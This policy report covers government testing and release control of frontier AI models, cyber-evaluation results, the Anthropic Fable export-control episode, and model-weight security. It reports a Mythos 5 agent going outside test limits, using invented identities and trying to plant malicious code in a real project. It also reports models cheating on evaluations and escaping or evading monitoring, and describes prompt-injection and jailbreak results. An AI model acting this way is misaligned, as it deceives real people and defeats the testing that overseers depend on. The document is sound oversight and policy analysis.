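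Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the text explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, and their makers have little reason to seek Washington's approval. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. Some American companies that publish weights do not know whether they may submit a model, and they worry that customers will prefer closed products that the government has reviewed.

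Several basic terms remain unknown: when the 30 days begin, whether officials can extend them, what happens if they run out, how partners qualify and whether a developer can appeal. The framework was still unpublished on 6 October, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators had asked the administration how much the industry had influenced the framework.

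### How the British institute works

AISI also relies on voluntary access. It has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, and by February 2024 it had begun testing models before release. That April it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. It has separate arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and, since 5 May 2026, Microsoft, which also signed with the American centre that day.

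The institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. As far as is publicly known, the institute applies no classified threshold and does not help choose who else may use a model. Its work goes beyond dangerous abilities to include attacks on the internal systems that companies use to monitor their own models, and tests of whether a model would sabotage safety research (AISI, 2026).

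The clearest difference is that Britain's AISI publishes many of its results under its own name, including results on American models that are not generally available. It also offers its testing software, Inspect, for free, and CAISI uses it for some of its own benchmarks. But nearly all the leading closed models belong to American companies. If those companies stopped cooperating, or the US government told them to stop, AISI could test only models available to the public.

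### Test results on Mythos and its successors

AISI uses two main kinds of cyber test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it has to attack a simulated network from start to finish.

Until April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level cyber challenges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview in the same comparison, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026). The difference is small, so OpenAI had probably roughly matched, within weeks, a model that Anthropic had kept off general sale.

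The harder test is a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts and may read and write up to 100 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt.

| Model | Results published in 2026 | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full takeovers in 10 attempts |
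|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese, open-weight) | July | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable American models | July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

A later version of Mythos Preview took over the network in six of ten attempts in May. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it also completed the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and no model had completed it before. The April version had got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack the industrial part.

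In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised that figure to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than either trend predicted. Government testers now have to build harder tests every few months, or the best models will all score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

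These results apply to weak targets. The ranges have no defenders watching the network and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and each was designed so that an attack would work. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Models also tend to do better with more computing power, so a test that limits it can hide an ability. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, meaning that models sometimes scored by a route the testers had not intended.

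The American government has published much less about Mythos Preview. CAISI's figures appear in an appendix to its July report on a Chinese model. They include results from ExploitBench, a public test in which a model receives a known flaw in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and builds the most powerful exploit it can. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% of the available points, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 38.1%. But GPT-5.5 did better on a set of difficult capture-the-flag problems, scoring 70.5% to Mythos Preview's 65.6%. A single threshold score would hide such differences, so a model's result on the NSA's benchmark depends heavily on which tests the agency has included.

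### When a test reaches real people

In the British institute's own testing in July 2026, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, across 10 of 122 runs. The institute had given the agents access to the internet, switched off their cyber safety filters and not told them to stay offline. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, as AISI (2026) reported in August.

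Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which invented online identities and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The project's maintainer rejected the code. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute found no evidence of harm but called it the clearest case it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without instructions to do so. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted that the institute's researchers could not establish whether or when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

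Realistic tests of dangerous models therefore carry their own risk. An agent with no internet access can do less damage, but it may also more easily work out that it is being tested and behave differently. AISI announced tighter security for its evaluations on 1 October. It had also turned the accident into a test. In simulations published in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted this kind of software supply chain attack more often than earlier OpenAI models.

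### Hijacking agents

The tests described so far measure what a model can do to others. CAISI also tests how well agents resist indirect prompt injection, which it calls agent hijacking. In January 2025 it published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reports experiments with an agent based on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent did routine office work in a simulated environment called AgentDojo, where some of the material it read contained an attacker's instructions.

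The best attack already known succeeded 11% of the time, so a developer who had tested the agent only against known attacks would have thought it fairly safe. Specialists from the British institute then helped write new attacks for this model, and the best of those succeeded 81% of the time. When the testers allowed 25 tries instead of one, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

A public competition found the same weakness in agents from many developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest backed by the British institute in which participants attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic situations. Of 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000, or about one in thirty, got an agent to break its rules, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. Despite that low rate, most agents broke most of the rules within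 10 to 100 attempts, and an attacker can easily send a hundred e-mails. Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to fool.

CAISI now has a private test, HijackEval, based on what it learned in 2025. Testers hide attacks in simulated e-mails, calendar entries and documents. They use the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and task, then run an automated system that keeps generating new ones. In July, the public attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It resisted the automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. This ranking is tentative because the automated part covered only one malicious task and one delivery method.

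### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI does not need a Chinese company's permission to test an open-weight model. It downloads the weights and runs the model on rented American servers, so the developer never sees the questions. The results apply to that copy, and the company's own service may behave differently. For GLM-5.2, the centre first reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

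GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, and its cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. This matches a British finding that recent open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI (2026) warns that the figure does not predict how quickly open models will match the later jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

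The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of 10 tasks that asked it to build an exploit step by step without stating a purpose. Anyone who downloads the weights can also remove the safeguards.

On 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the two institutes published a joint test of the model. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. In the Chrome test it never gained full control over what the attacked program does next, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. CAISI (2026) describes the findings as preliminary, partly because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the testers could run.

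A former State Department official, writing for Just Security, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. Speed matters because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it. A report published after the weights are released can warn users and defenders, but it cannot change the release.

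### The case for secrecy and the objections to it

Governments have good reasons to keep some parts of their testing secret. Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model then scores well because it has seen the answers. CAISI's results suggest this is a real problem. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on a well-known public programming test, fairly close to Mythos Preview's 89.6%. On a private test that CAISI wrote, the scores were 41.7% and 80.1%. The two tests contain different tasks, so leaked questions may explain only part of the wider gap on the private test. Publishing a threshold would also let a developer adjust a model to score just below it, and would show foreign intelligence services which abilities worry the NSA.

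However, much of what the administration has withheld is not classified. The benchmark and the threshold are secret by law, but the framework is unclassified and simply has not been published. According to The Next Web, a White House official said the administration did not intend to share something with everyone just because it was unclassified.

Smaller developers object that they cannot follow rules they have not seen. One of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Those companies compete with the ones left out. A start-up cannot tell whether its model qualifies for review, how long a review would take, or whether its customers will get early access. Some critics call the arrangement a licensing system in practice.

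De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models and keep some of the details secret. She points out that under export rules, officials have long published the encryption key length or chip speed that triggers a review while keeping their assessment methods classified. A similar threshold is harder to set for AI. Several laws base theirs on the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to measure, but developers can now improve a model greatly with further training that barely changes the total. A public list of the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review would be vaguer, but it would let developers make a reasonable guess about whether their models would be reviewed.

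She also wants a time limit on reviews, after which the company could release the model, as well as written reasons, a right of appeal and annual statistics. None of these would reveal test questions. There are strong security reasons for keeping the benchmark secret, but they do not apply to the time limits or the criteria for choosing partners.

Outsiders also cannot check whether the tests are any good. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory examine the benchmark. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and take no money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. The review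 would add time and cost to a process that the administration deliberately shortened, but it would let experts check the benchmark without making it public.

CAISI's unclassified reports could have provided some of that check, but in June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its findings. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to allow publication where possible. In a statement, he argued that the research also helps American developers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI published its two reports on Chinese models the following month, so any ban was not total. In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, complained in a letter to the Commerce Department that CAISI no longer published some of its results (Khanna, 2026). If the centre reports only on foreign models, the public gets useful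 warnings about those but no independent assessment of the American models that most Americans use.

In August a group of senators asked the administration which agencies decide on a model's release, under what legal authority, and whether independent experts can take part. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days. Their letter, the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), also argues that a predictable process ultimately needs a statute.

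On 13 October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, the Republican chair of the Senate's military cybersecurity subcommittee, released a letter that focused on who tests models. They wrote to Jay Clayton, the head of the president's AI task force, and Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, after companies and researchers had begun examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or behaved unexpectedly in other ways. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they want CAISSI to have the money and technical staff to keep pace with new models, and the centre, the Energy Department and its national laboratories to be able to test those models independently for serious national-security risks. They also want qualified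 private testers to add to the government's work. More testers would make it easier to notice one tester's mistakes, provided that developers gave all of them access.

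## When a government restricts access to a model

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed compulsory licences for AI models, the Commerce Department used export law to impose a licence requirement on two new Anthropic models. Anthropic took both offline worldwide. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back its next model at officials' request.

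### From release to recall and back

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Selected companies were already using Mythos Preview through that programme to repair their software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. The company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that got slightly past them would usually not produce anything dangerous.

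Anthropic had told the government several times that the release was coming. A source close to the company told Axios that nobody objected. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also reports Anthropic's claim that officials had explicitly approved the release.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards) and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

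Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed with a letter at 5:21 p.m., requiring Anthropic to get a government licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and threatening criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

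Two weeks of daily talks led to a partial clearance that left Fable 5 blocked. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In a letter described by Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick set out what Anthropic had agreed to do:

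- look for security risks and deal with them without waiting to be told
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

He added that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic has published a longer list of commitments, which the jailbreak prompted but which also cover future models. When a model significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic promises to give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and to have engineers on hand during the tests. It will also set aside computing power for government research and share its threat reports before publication.

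### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In his account, reported in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), officials imposed the controls reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by pausing access while it investigated the problem.

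Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter did not specify the danger. Officials had described the evidence only verbally, and it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Amazon had already told Anthropic about its finding, so the company probably knew what worried the officials, but it did not think the finding justified a recall.

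The disagreement is over whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but all eight of the other models that Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was defending its own product, so its results should be read with caution. However, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's reaction seemed far out of proportion. The researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. The government has not published any tests that contradict Anthropic's results.

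Officials could still reasonably have worried about what the next jailbreak would unlock. Fable used the same model as Mythos 5, behind filters, and Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But no developer knows how to build safeguards that nobody can bypass. Reddie (2026) warns in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a rule demanding perfect safeguards may be incompatible with having useful frontier models.

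The government accepted an imperfect fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the jailbreak looks like a weak reason for an emergency recall.

The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, describe an earlier dispute over those partners. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications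 company when the government asked. Even so, the NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Commerce then cleared Mythos 5 before Fable, for named organisations, although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. That suggests officials cared at least as much about who had the model as about Fable's filters.

Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February after a dispute over contract terms. Allies of the administration deny any connection. No public evidence settles the question, and the suspicion would be easier to dismiss if the government had applied a published standard.

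Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much more a technique lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. A scale like this could help officials decide when to intervene, but they might not want to rely on one written by the companies they supervise.

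### How export law reached a model on American servers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, can privately notify a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The June letter instead covered every foreign national in the world.

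The restriction could apply to foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed export" doctrine. If an American company shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to India. Lutnick's letter applied the same idea to using a model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by blocking Americans as well as foreigners. The rule also covered the company's foreign employees.

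*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used that power. The other is a regulation against exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

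The main legal difficulty is that customers who use Fable never receive the model. They send questions to a server that holds the weights, and it returns answers. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions are still on its website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology and that, under a 2016 rule, potential access alone does not count.

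Commerce could reply that access lets a rival copy a model's abilities by distillation, which Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing. But the Harvard essay points to a close parallel in the existing rules, which don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another theory, that each answer is itself controlled technology if it contains information needed to build another controlled item. The letter did not rely on that theory, and it named the models but no particular outputs.

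The regulation on military intelligence also fits poorly. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' capabilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide rule based on that concern. Under that rule, a Canadian programmer fixing a website needed a licence on the same terms as a Russian spy. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Fortune that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground" and might also raise free-speech problems, because courts have treated published code as protected speech.

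Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether Commerce had followed the required procedure. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), cites a part of the 2018 act that they read as requiring interagency consultation and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology to control. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said no interagency review had taken place and none was necessary. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but that BIS does not need their formal approval to send an "is informed" letter. His answer, reported by S&P Global (2026), covers the ordinary procedure for such letters but doesn't show that Commerce could skip the steps in the section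 on emerging technology, which the four members had asked about.

Kessler also denied that the decision was based on Jassy's call and said the government had evaluated the risks itself. When pressed on who had evaluated them, he pointed to CAISI.

Legion, a litigation software company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on the order.

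### GPT-5.6 and the request that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI received no such letter, but Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House had asked it to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

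The next day OpenAI released the model to a small group, around 20 organisations according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had agreed to this because it seemed the quickest way to a general release. It objected to making the arrangement permanent, saying that it kept good tools from the defenders who needed them. In OpenAI's own tests, the most powerful version could find flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

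CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI released the model to everyone two days later. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). Without knowing what changed, outsiders cannot judge whether the two-week delay made the model safer. Altman supported government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

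### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress argues that these events amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorised. The administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it, and companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. Groups with quite different politics agree. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, calls the June letter the mandatory preclearance that the president's order had disclaimed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that a company cannot find out how to get approval, because the administration doesn't seem to know either.

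The White House rejects the description. After the reports about GPT-5.6, an official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official also said that the June order bars mandatory licensing (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

The order's wording is narrower than the official's description. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models may be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot use that section as the source of a licensing power, but the order does not stop Commerce from using a power it claims under another law, so the June letter did not strictly break the order. However, the letter explicitly imposed a licence requirement with criminal penalties, so the official's description was wrong about Anthropic for 18 days.

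That description is more accurate for OpenAI, which could legally have refused, though it may have had less freedom in practice. An administration official told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. At the July hearing, Kessler, the head of the export bureau BIS, was asked what would make the next company come forward. He said BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any developer that ignored the route in the June order. His answer tied the scheme to the threat of export controls, which makes it hard to call the scheme purely voluntary.

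It also differs from an ordinary licensing system, in which applicants can usually read the criteria and often get a deadline and a right of appeal. Companies here risk refusal without those protections. The threat may also be weaker than it looks. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, an essay on the June order, predicts that courts would quickly block a compulsory scheme with no plausible basis in statute. It suggests that large developers have their own reasons to cooperate, since a group of "trusted partners" chosen with the government could protect them from smaller competitors. If so, fear of another letter only partly explains OpenAI's behaviour.

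### The case for an emergency power

Most of these critics want the government to have some power to restrict access. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute and on technical evidence. Export law is a poor substitute for such a statute because it depends on the customer's nationality, and a dangerous model is just as dangerous in the hands of an American criminal.

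The center would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure, give those affected access to the courts and possibly let Congress override the decision. It wants these limits to apply whatever legal authority the government uses, so that officials couldn't avoid them by going back to export law. In one of its examples, an administration without these limits could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election and leave out the Democrats.

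The June order came a little over four hours after Anthropic's first reported warning, too soon for a court to review it beforehand. A judge could still have examined the evidence within days, which might have shortened the shutdown or shown that it was justified. Who may sue also matters, because Anthropic complied and negotiated with officials it would have to deal with again, and one of its customers brought the challenge.

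Others doubt that restricting models does much good. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that criminals don't care about export rules and that the government should focus on making computer systems harder to attack. His objection is reasonable when older models already have the same abilities. A temporary block makes more sense when a model can do something that no available model can, because defenders can use the time to repair their systems.

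The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the order does not say who decides if government testers and a developer still disagree when the 30-day review ends. It argues that only Congress can create and fund an independent body to make that decision. Mayer Brown mentions a smaller step that needs no new law. BIS could publish the technical features that concern it in a temporary category of the export control list, so every developer would know which models might need a licence.

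### The bills in Congress

On 23 July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House with four cosponsors. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, they took it from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they had released seven weeks earlier. The Washington Examiner reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill as introduced would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called the longer draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

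Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two rival proposals have appeared. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared all three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission restrict a model's access to the market. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, which should address Bullock's main objection to the earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act.

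| Proposal | Main differences | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, House) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Introduced in July and since revised; not law |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff, Senate) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Proposed; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Places government evaluators inside AI companies; makes developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others; allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

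The MONITOR Act would turn the informal approvals of June and July into an open legal requirement. Fable 5 would have needed a decision before 9 June, and the White House could no longer deny that it was giving permission to a company in OpenAI's position. The FRONTIER Act would leave developers freer, but it would let a regulator block dangerous models without binding safety standards. The regulator would need some other test of what counts as dangerous, or companies would face much the same uncertainty as in June. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, since it would put officials inside companies while they are still building a model.

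The Center for American Progress also mentions the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by August, as an early attempt to deal with some of the same problems. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would fill the gap in export law by letting BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June, and Mayer Brown takes it as a sign that Congress did not think BIS already had that power. If it passed without the limits the critics want, Commerce could send another letter like the one it sent Anthropic, with a much stronger legal basis.

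Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not take effect until the middle of 2028.

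## Protecting model weights and data centres from theft

Access lists and export controls work only while the developer controls every copy of a model's weights. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights, it can run the model on its own computers indefinitely, and the US government cannot switch it off.

### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights avoids the high cost of training it and pays only the much lower cost of running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

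A developer can block a customer who asks for malicious code, but it cannot see what a thief does with a stolen model on other machines. The thief can retrain the model to stop refusing such requests, and the developer cannot get the file back. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

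Frontier model weights are easier to protect because they are so large. They can fill a terabyte or more, so nobody can memorise them as an engineer might memorise a training method, and copying them out takes time, during which someone may notice. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank IAPS that draws on 21 experts, calls weights "uniquely defensible" for this reason.

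A rival can copy a model without stealing its weights by training its own model on the original's answers, a method called distillation. The copy is imperfect because it learns only from answers to the questions the rival thought to ask, and the rival still needs its own researchers and computing power. Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, because the rival needs only accounts on the same service that paying customers use.

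### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight theft now uses the scale from RAND's 2024 study. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. They included a method if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

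Many routes to theft are ordinary, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords and a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected server. Others are espionage techniques, such as reading the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off, tampering with hardware before delivery, or blackmailing an employee. Some cost little, and RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

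For each route, the experts scored five classes of attacker from one to five on how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company. If a class scored above one, the security level meant to stop that class had to include a defence against the route. Each level also includes everything the levels below it require.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
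|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | A second login step; a record of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Limits on what authorised staff can copy; a programme against insider threats |
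| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services, which can each run more than 100 a year | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware; confidential computing |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network; protection comparable to that for top secret information |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. Above that, they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought SL3 would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Public evidence can't resolve this disagreement, because several of the national security experts said that most such attacks they knew of had never become public. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work. RAND offered the whole scale as a rough guide for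 security teams, not as a certification standard.

### A laboratory at SL3 and a foreign intelligence service

Suppose that a laboratory with a one-terabyte model meets SL3 in full, and a capable intelligence service decides to steal the weights.

Under RAND's benchmark, only 20 people can copy a model's weights, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. An isolated network where researchers can work freely is open to 50 people, and up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through a machine that limits how much data comes out. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code.

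The limit on outgoing data provides much of the protection, so its exact value matters a lot. RAND suggests that each researcher might get a quota of one gigabyte a month, with no more than 50 accounts. A compressed version of the model that still works well might take up 250 gigabytes, a quarter of the original size. One spy using one quota would need almost 21 years to get that out, while an intelligence service that had taken over all 50 accounts would need five months. RAND also suggests keeping total output below 1% of the size of the weights per year, which for this model is 10 gigabytes, but 50 full quotas add up to 600 gigabytes a year. A laboratory that adopted the quotas without adding them up would be much less safe than it thought, although its monitoring might still catch the theft.

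The laboratory runs background checks on all employees and screens those with access to the weights every six months. These checks may not be enough against an intelligence service, which can threaten an engineer's relatives abroad or help a promising graduate apply for a job. A private company cannot see the intelligence files that might reveal either tactic.

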